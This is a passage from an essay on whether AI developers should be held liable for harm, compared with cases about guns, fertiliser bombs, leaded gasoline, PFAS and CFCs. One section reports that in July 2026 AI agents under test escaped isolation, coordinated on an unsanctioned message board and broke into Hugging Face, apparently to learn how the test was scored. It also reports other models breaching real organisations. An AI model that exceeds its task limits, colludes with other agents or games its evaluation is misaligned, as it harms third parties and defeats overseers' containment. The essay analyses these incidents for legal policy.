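An AI developer sued over a criminal's use of its chatbot could cite this ruling, but it would help less than it seems to. The 2005 Act blocks ordinary negligence claims against gun makers, which is the only reason the Court had to ask whether they were accomplices. AI developers have no such federal immunity, so a plaintiff could argue that they were careless without having to show that they wanted a crime to succeed. The Court also did not say the gun makers were morally blameless. Kagan described what Mexico had plausibly alleged about these sales as "a lesser wrong", and wrote that responsible manufacturers might well impose limits on their dealers.

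In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that Congress passed the Act so that voters and their representatives, rather than courts, would set the rules for guns. This argument is stronger for guns than for AI, because American gun dealers need a federal licence and must run background checks on most buyers, while a frontier developer can release a model without anyone's permission.

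### Fertiliser bombs

Fertiliser makers have a better excuse than gun makers because their product isn't meant to hurt anyone. Ammonium nitrate delivers nitrogen directly to plants, but bombers can also use it, as Discover's *The Chemistry of Mass Murder* explained after the Oklahoma City bombing.

In February 1993 terrorists exploded a fertiliser bomb under the World Trade Center, killing six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the building, sued the fertiliser's manufacturers for negligence and for selling a defective product. Bassler (1997) granted the manufacturers' motion to dismiss the case in *Port Authority of NY and NJ v. Arcadian Corp*. The appeal court upheld the dismissal in *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, with Roth writing the opinion. The court held that the manufacturers had no duty to guard against a crime they could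 not reasonably have foreseen, and that the terrorists' actions had broken the chain of causation.

In April 1995 another fertiliser bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Victims and survivors sued ICI Explosives. Their lawyers argued that the industry knew how easily people could turn ammonium nitrate into a bomb, and that ICI should have used an additive to make it less explosive (Los Angeles Times' *Blast Survivors Sue Chemical Manufacturer*). They also accused ICI of selling explosive-grade ammonium nitrate, while ICI maintained that it had sold ordinary fertiliser pellets (Los Angeles Times' *Cochran’s Bombing Suit Is Dismissed*). They lost too. The appeal court ruled that the bombers' crime was an unforeseeable, independent cause of the deaths, and that the product was no more dangerous than an ordinary consumer, such as a farmer, would expect (LexPlug's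 *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*).

It is hard to accept that the Oklahoma City bombing was "unforeseeable". Opponents of the Vietnam War had killed a researcher with a fertiliser bomb at the University of Wisconsin in 1970, and the World Trade Center attack came only two years before Oklahoma City. The stronger defence was that ICI could have done little. In 1998 a US National Research Council panel studied additives and knew of no practical one that would stop bombers from using bulk fertiliser.

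AI developers can't use the first defence, that the crime was unforeseeable. They publish reports on how criminals might misuse their models, test for that misuse before release and tell investors about it. A developer whose model helps somebody make a weapon will have predicted that kind of crime in writing, so it has to argue that it could not reasonably have done more.

The Port Authority was also a defendant over the 1993 attack. According to the lawyers Reardon and McGarry, two men left a rented van on a ramp in its underground garage, lit the fuse and walked away. The Port Authority's own security planners had warned in 1985 that someone might do this, but the garage stayed open to the public. In 2005 a jury put 68% of the fault on the Port Authority and 32% on the terrorists, according to JURIST's *New York court hears appeal on liability for 1993 World Trade Center* (2011). New York's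 highest court overturned the judgment in 2011 because a public body providing security has governmental immunity, which a private company couldn't claim. Twice the bombers' share of the blame may be too large a share for a landlord, but the jury had good reason to treat the Port Authority more harshly than courts treated the fertiliser makers, because it could have closed the garage.

### Licensing the buyer

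Governments deal with explosives mainly by controlling who gets them. US federal law has required explosives manufacturers and dealers to hold a licence since 1970, and since 2003 almost anyone who acquires explosives has needed a licence or permit, with a background check. Owners must keep explosives in secure stores and report a theft within 24 hours of discovering it. These rules make it harder for terrorists to get explosives while still letting quarries use them at full strength.

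Fertiliser was harder to control because farmers buy it by the tonne. Terry Nichols, one of the Oklahoma City conspirators, bought his under a false name from a farm co-operative in Kansas. The European Union has since barred the general public, but not farmers, from buying ammonium nitrate with a high nitrogen content, and it requires sellers to report suspicious transactions. The ban inconveniences home gardeners very little because they can use another fertiliser.

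An AI developer can likewise let a hospital's verified security team use a model to probe the hospital's network, while refusing an anonymous customer the same use. Licensing would protect less well against the theft of a model than the theft of explosives, because a thief can copy the model's weights any number of times, whereas a stolen crate of dynamite runs out. A developer with a dangerous model therefore needs better security than an explosives warehouse.

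### Misuse when the maker can watch

Once a gun leaves the factory, its maker can't see who holds it or where it is pointed. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can read each request. It can also refuse individual requests, close an account, or withdraw a feature from every customer overnight. If a gun maker could inspect the target before each shot and lock the trigger, few people would excuse it for a murder because the gun had worked as designed.

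Because of this control, a developer also can't rely on the facts that protected Remington and Smith & Wesson, which sold through intermediaries and could say they knew nothing about the eventual killer. A developer often deals directly with the user. If a customer has spent a week asking how to poison a reservoir, the developer has a specific reason to distrust that customer, and nobody alleged that the gun's sellers had such a reason to distrust Lanza's mother. A chatbot's help is also less passive than Twitter's, because the model writes an answer for that user.

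How much responsibility follows is debatable. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that a nuclear plant's operator remains liable for harm done by third parties if it failed to take adequate security measures. They conclude that AI companies should keep clear responsibility for harm from their systems even if others misuse them. But holding an operator with inadequate security liable for sabotage doesn't imply that a developer with good safeguards must answer for every fraud that gets past them.

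A developer also can't defend poor safeguards by showing that its competitors' are equally poor. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that lost its cargo because it had no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one, but the court still found the owner careless because a receiver cost so much less than the cargo.

Safeguards also block honest users. Suppose 10 million people ask a model about a certain technique for breaking into computers, and 100 of them are criminals. A filter that stops 90% of the criminals and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else will turn away 90 criminals and about 100,000 honest people, or some 1,100 for each criminal. Blocking that many is easily justified if the crime could shut down a country's hospitals, but not if it is reading a neighbour's e-mail. Reading everyone's requests also intrudes on their privacy, and a patient criminal can split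 a job into pieces that each look harmless. Developers therefore have a duty to use controls in proportion to the harm, but not to prevent every crime.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control and ends up in roughly the gun maker's position. But unlike the gun maker, the developer had a choice, so a developer that releases a dangerous model this way can't later cite its lack of control as an excuse.

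### When nobody pulls the trigger

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. It seemed to METR that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

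Gun makers usually argue in their defence that someone else pulled the trigger, but that argument isn't available here because no criminal gave the agents this target. Some people who worry about AI would say that the danger came from what the agents could do, rather than from a defect. Kierans and colleagues argue more generally that the underlying capabilities of general-purpose models can pose threats, whatever use their makers intend.

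The Hugging Face attack supports this only partly. The agents would have failed without the skill to break into a well-defended company, and OpenAI was deliberately testing that skill. But the attack also could not have happened if the agents had stayed within the limits of their task or if the barriers meant to contain them had held. Those failures are defects in the ordinary sense. The case resembles Eldridge's gun that fires unexpectedly, except that the agents also chose their target.

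Capability makes such a defect more dangerous. Let t be the chance that an agent oversteps its limits during a task by trying to break into a system, and s the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Over N tasks, the expected number of break-ins is N × t × s. If t is one in 1,000, an agent that succeeds 1% of the time will cause about 10 break-ins in a million tasks, while one that succeeds 50% of the time will cause about 500. To get back to 10, the developer would have to cut t by a factor of 50, to one in 50,000. A fault that was tolerable in last year's model may therefore be too dangerous in a more capable one, even if it occurs no more often.

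Product liability law fits this kind of accident poorly. It applies mainly to companies that sell things, and OpenAI was using these agents itself. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement also generally requires a plaintiff alleging a design defect to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Hugging Face could point to stronger isolation. But if that wouldn't have been enough, and nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable agent that reliably stays within its limits, OpenAI could argue that its design wasn't defective because no safer one existed. It would be odd for a company to owe its victims less because it went ahead before anyone knew how to do the work safely.

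### Blasting, and Gabriel Weil's proposal

Some activities are dangerous even when done carefully, and the law has long held the people who do them liable for the harm. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for the damage to the neighbours' houses, however skilfully he set the charge. The older Restatement calls such activities abnormally dangerous and lists six factors for identifying them, which Eldridge quotes in *Kelley*. The table applies these factors to blasting and to frontier AI agents.

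| Factor | Blasting in a town | Running frontier AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Yes | Agents have attacked real organisations, but nobody knows how often to expect it |
| Harm likely to be great | Yes | Limited so far; possibly catastrophic |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Shock waves and debris remain | No developer can yet guarantee that agents stay within their limits |
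| Not in common use | Few people do it | Many people use agents, but few companies develop frontier models |
| Unsuitable for the place | Yes | Little help, since an agent can reach computers anywhere |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Depends on the project | Disputed |

Kelley's lawyers tried to use this doctrine against the gun maker and failed. Maryland applied it only to owners and occupiers of land, and courts elsewhere had held that it covers people who use a dangerous product, not those who make or sell it. The second limit protects a gun maker, but it would give much less protection to a developer that runs the agents on its own computers. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was using the product, as a blaster uses dynamite, and not just making it.

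The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Under negligence law, a victim has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. This is difficult when nobody knows how to control the system, and courts seldom ask whether a careful company should have carried on with the activity at all. If the developer has to pay for harm whether or not it was careless, it has a financial reason to ask that question itself and to look for precautions that no judge would have thought of. Weil adds that punitive damages in smaller accidents could stand in for damages too large to pay or insure.

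A builder who uses dynamite to clear the ground for a hospital still has to pay for his neighbours' broken windows. Applying the same rule to AI developers might lead them to abandon projects that would benefit everyone else, because they would pay for all the harm their models do but capture only a small part of the good. But if the public wants more hospitals or AI research than the market provides, it can subsidise them, which spreads the cost more fairly than leaving it with the people harmed.

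Under Weil's rule, a developer would be strictly liable only for the kind of harm that makes its activity abnormally dangerous, not for every petty fraud that somebody committed with its AI. A blaster, similarly, isn't strictly liable to a passer-by who trips over his toolbox. The harder problem for Weil is that judges have applied the doctrine to a short list of mostly physical hazards, and they may be reluctant to add software. A legislature could settle the matter by naming the AI systems that the doctrine covers.

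As in the Cutter case, having to pay under such a rule would not mean that the developer had behaved badly.

### Duties that remain

A model that is very good at finding flaws in software will always be useful to attackers, so its developer can't have a duty to make it harmless. The developer can still remove dangers that don't make the model more useful, just as a gunmaker can design a pistol that a three-year-old can't fire. No customer needs an agent that attacks companies outside its task, or a test environment with an unintended route to the internet.

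The developer can also choose who gets the ability first. If the maintainers of widely used programs can use the model to find and repair flaws before everyone else gets access, it will be less useful to criminals later. Guns have no equivalent, because arming the police first doesn't make people less vulnerable to bullets. After wider release, the developer can check who its most demanding customers are, watch for signs of an attack and act on what it sees. Its advertising should be consistent with these precautions. A company that repeats Remington's mistake by boasting that its model can break into anything should expect to attract customers who want to do that.

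For some abilities these measures won't be enough. A developer should withhold an ability altogether, as Maryland did with Saturday Night Specials, if very few people have a legitimate use for it, a single misuse could kill thousands, and the developer can't reliably tell legitimate users from dangerous ones. If the ability can't be separated from the rest of the model, the developer might have to hold back the whole product. That would be costly, but the developer has a weak case for selling a product if it can neither remove the danger nor control it.

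## People who bear the risk without buying the product: leaded gasoline, PFAS and CFCs

A third-party risk bearer is someone exposed to a product's danger who neither bought nor used it, such as Olen Kelley, whom a robber shot with a revolver. Smokers bought their cigarettes, although their families breathed the smoke too. An AI catastrophe would harm more than the developers' customers, so companies that polluted everyone's air and water are closer precedents than cigarette makers.

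In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies AI risks partly by whether they are externalities. It treats the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons as mostly confined to those involved. This is hard to accept, because the victims of an engineered epidemic would have had no dealings with the attacker or the developer.

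### Leaded gasoline before 1925

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in how fuel burned that limited their power. It was cheap; according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), a penny's worth treated a gallon of gasoline. Sales began in February 1923. The next year, General Motors and its partners set up the Ethyl Corporation, whose name did not mention lead.

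Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. A director at the Service opposed an investigation because it might take a year and ordinary use of leaded gasoline would show whether it was dangerous (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985, *A 'gift of God'?*). When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Thomas Midgley, who led the research at General Motors, replied that the company had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data.

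General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. By the end of the negotiations, the Ethyl Corporation had the right to approve the Bureau's papers before publication.

In late October 1924, five of the 49 people who worked in one part of Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and another 35 fell ill. Some of the victims hallucinated and became violent. Kovarik counts seven deaths at Bayway and at least 12 at two other plants. Midgley blamed careless workers. He washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters and said he could do so every day without risk, although he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

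The Bureau of Mines published its findings the day after the fifth death and said the danger to the public seemed remote. Critics pointed out that the investigators had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and hadn't let lead dust build up. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded gasoline.

### The 1925 conference

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales in May 1925, and on 20 May the Surgeon General brought manufacturers, trade unionists and doctors together in Washington. Frank Howard, speaking for the company, said that civilisation depended on motor fuel and called tetraethyl lead, which would save petroleum, an "apparent gift of God". Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, replied that it was no gift of God to the men it had killed.

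Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had warned the month before that the poisoning would develop very gradually. He expected almost every driver to be using leaded fuel before anyone in power noticed the danger, according to Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. At the conference he said that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise a mild case of poisoning from inhaled lead. If he was right, most victims would never know they had been poisoned.

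Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before, promised on the industry's behalf that the company would stop distributing leaded gasoline at once if anyone showed that it was an actual danger to the public. But he said that people should not discard such an important material "on the basis of opinion". Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that this demand for proof delayed controls on environmental lead for nearly four decades. Henderson wanted the opposite rule, that nobody could sell such a substance for general use until somebody had proved it harmless.

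Unlike the tobacco companies, the makers of leaded gasoline faced a public argument about the danger, covered on newspaper front pages, before most of the exposure happened. The public still breathed the lead for another half-century, so open debate about a danger is no substitute for a decision to prevent it. Similarly, AI developers can point to their own warnings, but those warnings don't replace a decision to prevent the harm.

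The industry was less honest about the alternatives. In April 1925 Midgley told fellow chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could do the job. Yet he had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene also reduced knocking, and Kovarik found that company memos often discussed these competitors. Alcohol worked well when it made up 10% to 20% of the fuel. Substitutes therefore existed, but this evidence doesn't show that they cost as little as a penny a gallon.

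### The committee's answer

The Surgeon General appointed a committee of medical experts, which studied 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers in about seven months. In January 1926 it reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for banning leaded gasoline. But it warned that longer and wider use might cause chronic disease, and it urged Congress to pay for further research.

The study had two weaknesses that mattered later. All the subjects were working adults, but lead does most of its damage to small children. One member's estimate of how much lead people would breathe also relied on a company test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Independent researchers who measured street air in the 1960s found far more lead than estimated.

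Congress never paid for the follow-up. Kehoe carried it out with the industry's money and found no evidence of a hazard. He ran a laboratory that the lead industry had built, and later described it as the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

Kehoe's rule also meant that the evidence that could stop the sale of ethyl gasoline would come only from selling it. In June 1925, Kehoe and Edgar wrote in *A Study of the Hazards Associated with the Sale and Distribution* that the best way to investigate its hazards was to observe people who had been exposed for a long time. The public would therefore become the subjects of an experiment without being asked.

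### Who has to prove what

Kehoe and Henderson were arguing about the burden of proof, which determines what happens while the evidence is incomplete. Let p be the probability that a product is seriously harmful, H the loss if people use a harmful product, and B the loss if they give up a harmless one. Banning the product is better when p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently, when p > B ÷ (B + H).

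If Kehoe's rule requires 95% certainty that a product is harmful before restricting it, the rule is right only when giving up a safe product would be 19 times as bad as keeping a harmful one. For leaded gasoline, losing a safe additive would have had to be 19 times as bad as poisoning the country. Henderson's rule, read as requiring 95% certainty that the product is safe, is right when keeping a harmful product would be 19 times as bad as giving up a safe one. If the two losses are equal, the evidence only has to show that harm is more likely than not. Neither rule is a neutral starting point, and the case for Henderson's gets stronger as the possible harm grows.

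The burden of proof also affects how fast the evidence arrives. Under Kehoe's rule, sales could continue as long as the danger was in doubt, so the company best placed to study it had a financial reason to learn slowly. Under Henderson's rule, the company would have earned nothing until it had good evidence of safety, so it would have wanted the research done quickly.

Taken literally, Henderson's rule would have kept every new product off the market. As a compromise, the government could have allowed sales for five years from 1926, charged the industry for independent tests of street dust and children's blood, and let the permission lapse unless the results were good. The committee suggested something like this but set no deadline, so sales continued after the research stopped. A government could give AI developers similar temporary permission for a model whose danger builds up slowly enough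 for tests to reveal it, but this would be much less useful against a sudden catastrophe.

### Patterson, Needleman and the phase-out

The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe. He had been trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, but his samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water and even his own hair. He concluded that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead.

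This undermined Kehoe's main argument, that people had always had lead in their bodies and that levels below a certain threshold did no harm. The ordinary people he treated as normal had been exposed too. Preindustrial people had about 0.016 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, while nearly every American child tested in the late 1970s had more than 5, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. Once a product reaches everybody, researchers have no unexposed group for comparison.

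Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 article before publication and wanted it to appear so that others could demolish it. Kovarik reports that Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job, but later work on Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment supported him.

Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, then found a way to measure children's past exposure. Lead stays in teeth, so he and his colleagues collected the baby teeth of about 2,500 schoolchildren. After allowing for differences such as family income, they found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school. Critics linked to the industry accused him of manipulating his data, but official inquiries cleared him. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* gives 1979, 54 years after Kehoe's promise, as the date of the first convincing evidence that fairly low exposure reduces IQ.

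The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits in 1972 without waiting for that evidence. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recounts that the agency believed the Clean Air Act let it act without irrefutable proof of harm. The Ethyl Corporation sued. A three-judge panel of the appeals court set the rules aside in 1974, but the full court restored them in 1976 and held that the law was precautionary. Another reason to remove lead was that it ruined catalytic converters, the devices that carmakers were fitting to meet limits on other pollutants. Without that commercial reason, the phase-out might have taken much longer.

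Gasoline contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead per gallon in 1973. By January 1986 the EPA had cut the limit to 0.1 grams. Average blood lead in young American children fell from about 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or 2.6 each on average. The estimated average loss for people born between 1966 and 1970 was 5.9 points. They used blood tests of 11,616 children from national surveys between 1976 and 2016, estimated earlier lead levels from how much leaded gasoline Americans bought each year, and applied published estimates of how many IQ points a child loses at each level.

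These totals are approximate because the figures for people born before the mid-1970s were estimated from a statistical relationship rather than blood tests, and some of the lead came from paint and pipes. Even half that loss would be enormous, but hardly any individual could have noticed it. A child who scores 97 instead of 100 looks healthy, and no parent could sue over the difference.

### DuPont, 3M and the drinking water

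PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and barely break down in nature. 3M made one of them, PFOA (also called C8), and DuPont used it to produce Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. PFOA from the plant got into the drinking water of people who lived nearby, so they were exposed whether or not they bought Teflon products.

*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examines 39 internal industry documents and concludes that the companies knew by 1970 that PFAS were highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed, about 40 years before public health researchers did. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* reports that 3M's researchers had also found PFAS in fish by the 1970s. The 39 documents came from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had sued DuPont, so they are unlikely to be a fair sample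 of the companies' files, and old warnings are easier to notice in hindsight.

DuPont exposed residents to more PFOA than its own standard allowed at the time, so we can fault it without hindsight. The journalist Nathaniel Rich reported in 2016 that DuPont's scientists had set an internal limit for PFOA in drinking water in 1991, and that the company found three times that limit in a local water supply the same year. It did not tell the residents.

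The story came out because a farmer named Tennant sued DuPont in 1998. The case established that the company had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA, some of which reached the Ohio River and local water. The EPA later pursued DuPont for failing to report what it knew, and DuPont settled for about $16.5 million. That was a record at the time, but less than 2% of the $1 billion a year DuPont was earning from products that depended on the chemical.

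Residents also brought a class action, and its settlement dealt with the burden of proof in an unusual way. The two sides agreed that three jointly chosen epidemiologists, known as the C8 Science Panel, would decide for each disease whether a link with C8 was more likely than not among people who had drunk the contaminated water for at least a year. If the panel found a link, DuPont could no longer dispute that C8 could cause that disease in these residents. If it didn't, the residents gave up their claims for that disease.

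About 69,000 people answered health questions and gave blood for payments of up to $400. The panel estimated their past exposure from the plant's emissions. In 2011 and 2012 it reported probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link with many other conditions. In 2017 DuPont and its spin-off Chemours settled more than 3,500 injury claims for $670.7 million.

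Kehoe promised to stop if somebody proved a danger, but he never said what would count as proof or who would judge it. The C8 settlement specified both, and what would follow from each finding. An AI developer that promises to stop when a model becomes too dangerous could likewise name the tests, the outside judges and the consequences in advance.

The cost of PFAS settlements is still growing. In 2023 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion, in instalments through 2036, and DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay $1.185 billion. New Jersey reached further settlements with these companies in 2025. Most of the water suppliers' money is for testing and filtering, so it does little for people who are already ill.

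Concealing the risk did more direct harm in Parkersburg than it would for a global AI catastrophe. If DuPont had told residents in 1991 that their water was contaminated, they could have bought filters or bottled water, whereas nothing people could buy would protect them from a future AI system that might kill everyone.

### A prediction about the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants in 1928. CFCs made refrigerators safer for the people who used them, because earlier models could leak poisonous or flammable gas, but they created a danger far from the refrigerators themselves.

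In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine atoms. Each atom would then destroy ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from most of that light, in a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can start again and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The expected results included more skin cancer and damage to crops worldwide. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss caused by CFCs.

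DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress that year that it would stop making CFCs if credible scientific evidence showed that they threatened health. Kehoe had made nearly the same promise. DuPont then spent much of the next decade opposing limits, arguing that the theory was unproven. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but producers kept selling them for refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1980 producers and users formed an alliance to lobby against further rules.

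In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in spring. DuPont publicly backed some international limits the following year. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC use by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic loss, so they did not insist on Kehoe's standard of proof.

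DuPont still hadn't accepted that the condition it had set had been met. In early 1988, when three US senators reminded the company of its promise, its chairman replied that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. A few weeks later, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

Governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol several times, and rich countries stopped almost all CFC production by 1996. Governments also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty and paid poorer countries to switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. A NASA-led study in 2009 estimated that without these controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. A United Nations assessment published in 2023 projected that the ozone layer would recover over most of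 the world by about 2040 and over the Antarctic by about 2066.

CFCs are the most encouraging of these precedents, because governments averted most of a predicted global harm. They also show why a company's conditional promise to stop is weak protection when the company decides whether the condition has been met. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would pace its work, taking "as long as is necessary to have confidence" in safety (DMNews, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026). This is a better promise than Kehoe's or DuPont's, because it puts the burden on showing safety. But Anthropic, whose investors expect a return, will judge when it has enough confidence.

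### Purchase, warning and exit

A seller can argue that a customer accepts a product's risk because the customer bought it, knew about the danger and could have stopped using it. Each of these reasons was doubtful for an addicted smoker whom the company had misled. They fail for a bystander even when the company is completely honest.

Sales of leaded gasoline reflected the preferences of drivers, but not those of a child on the pavement who breathed the exhaust. Her parents could not protect her by switching to unleaded fuel, because in a city with a million similar cars, that would have removed only about a millionth of the lead from the exhaust. The California report similarly says that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI.

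A warning is evidence of consent only if the person who hears it can refuse. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, and they could decline to buy the shares, but as DMNews remarks, nobody asked everyone else for consent.

Continuing to live in a society that develops AI also doesn't amount to accepting it, because people have no way to opt out of the risk. John Locke argued in the 17th century that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. David Hume replied in 1748 that this was like saying a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, although he had been carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. People who dislike a country can sometimes emigrate, but moving elsewhere would not protect them from a global catastrophe.

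Some AI catastrophes would kill AI executives as well as bystanders. The executives' exposure is some evidence that they sincerely think the risk is worth taking, but it doesn't give them the authority to impose that risk on others, just as Midgley's willingness to wash his hands in tetraethyl lead gave him no right to put it in other people's air.

### Consenting on other people's behalf

A developer might reply that people would agree to the risk if they understood what AI could do for them. Doctors rely on this kind of hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious accident victim. They can't ask him, waiting could kill him, and almost anyone in his position would say yes. But if he carries a card refusing blood transfusions, his actual refusal overrides what most people would want.

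Neither condition holds for AI. Developers and governments can ask people, and reasonable people disagree. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more generally that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Someone who would have sold a painting for $100 yesterday, if asked, doesn't have to sell it at that price today. Asking what people would accept, as contractualists do, can still help test whether an arrangement is fair, but it can't show that anyone has agreed to it.

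An elected government has a better claim to decide for bystanders. It permits cars, power stations and chemical plants that endanger even people who voted against them, and society could hardly function otherwise. But leaded gasoline shows that government approval can give bystanders little protection. The Surgeon General told the 1925 conference that no federal law let his service restrict interstate shipment of the additive, even if it proved harmful. The industry supplied most of the evidence at the conference, and the government failed to fund the research its own experts had called for. The children who lost the most IQ points were born 40 years later.

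A government's decision can reasonably substitute for consent only if the government has independent evidence and the power to refuse, and reviews its decision as it learns more. Failing to pass a law does not count as consenting on anyone's behalf. Even a careful American decision would cover only Americans, whereas a dangerous AI system could kill people in countries that had no say. The Montreal Protocol came closer to worldwide consent than any company or single government could, because nearly every state negotiated or joined it, although children and people living under dictators still had no say.

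AI's benefits to bystanders bear more on whether the risk is fair than on whether bystanders consented to it. People who didn't drive also gained from leaded gasoline, through cheaper deliveries and faster ambulances. Howard could fairly cite those gains, but they came mostly from good fuel, which didn't need lead. According to Kovarik, the World Bank estimated in 1996 that phasing lead out would save more than ten times as much in health care as it cost. A bystander who gets a new medicine from AI has much less to complain about than one who gets only the danger, especially if no safer technology could have produced the medicine. But unlike a dissatisfied customer, who can stop paying, a bystander has to accept whatever combination of benefits and risks the developer chooses.

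### What people say they want

Surveys can at least test the claim that the public would approve. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. While 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, 25% rated its benefits as high. When Gallup asked Americans that spring to choose between safety rules and speed, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed.

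The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, reported an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans that came close to measuring views on the burden of proof. In it, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Henderson argued for the same burden of proof in 1925. The survey's wording probably raised the figure, since few people will defend something that hasn't been "proven safe", and the question didn't mention patients who might die waiting.

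In the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, the median share of people mainly concerned about AI was 34%, ranging from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. An American majority for caution therefore doesn't establish what people worldwide want.

All of these surveys predate the break-ins by AI agents in July 2026, so concern may have grown since. They also don't measure how large the risk is, because the public may be wrong to worry about AI, just as it was wrong not to worry about lead. People who say they are concerned may be thinking of their jobs or fake videos rather than extinction. Respondents don't have to give anything up when they answer, so the results are weak evidence of what people would sacrifice for safety. Since a majority can't consent for the minority, surveys are more useful as evidence against a claim of consent than for one. A developer that says the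 public would accept the risk if asked has to explain why most Americans chose rules over speed when Gallup asked them.

### Poisons that people could measure

AI developers can fairly argue that the evidence of harm was stronger for these pollutants than it is for their products. Lead was a known poison, and the only doubt in 1925 was whether small amounts would hurt the public. The mechanism by which CFCs destroy ozone followed from chemistry that others could test in a laboratory. No comparable evidence yet supports the arguments for an AI catastrophe, so it is harder to say that a developer knows it is doing serious harm.

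| | Leaded gasoline | PFOA | CFCs | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the danger grows | Over decades | Over decades | Over decades | Possibly very fast, after years of little visible harm |
| What people can measure | Lead in blood, teeth and ice | PFOA in blood and water | Chlorine and ozone in the air | Test results and incidents, but no agreed measure of the danger |
| Substitutes | Alcohol, benzene, better refining | Other chemicals, some also harmful | Other refrigerants | Narrower tools for some uses |

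These pollutants built up slowly, which counts in their sellers' favour in a comparison with AI developers. Governments had time to correct their mistakes, and the corrections worked even when they came very late. Blood lead fell within a few years after leaded gasoline was phased out, although this didn't restore the IQ points already lost. A government that waited for comparable evidence about a fast-moving AI disaster might get it too late to act.

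Measurement helped only once someone independent was doing it. According to Mielke, nobody could measure small enough amounts of lead to study its wider effects before the 1940s, and even then the discovery was made by Patterson, a geochemist working on something else. Patterson could collect snow without Ethyl's permission, but outsiders who want to measure the danger from a frontier model need the developer to give them access.

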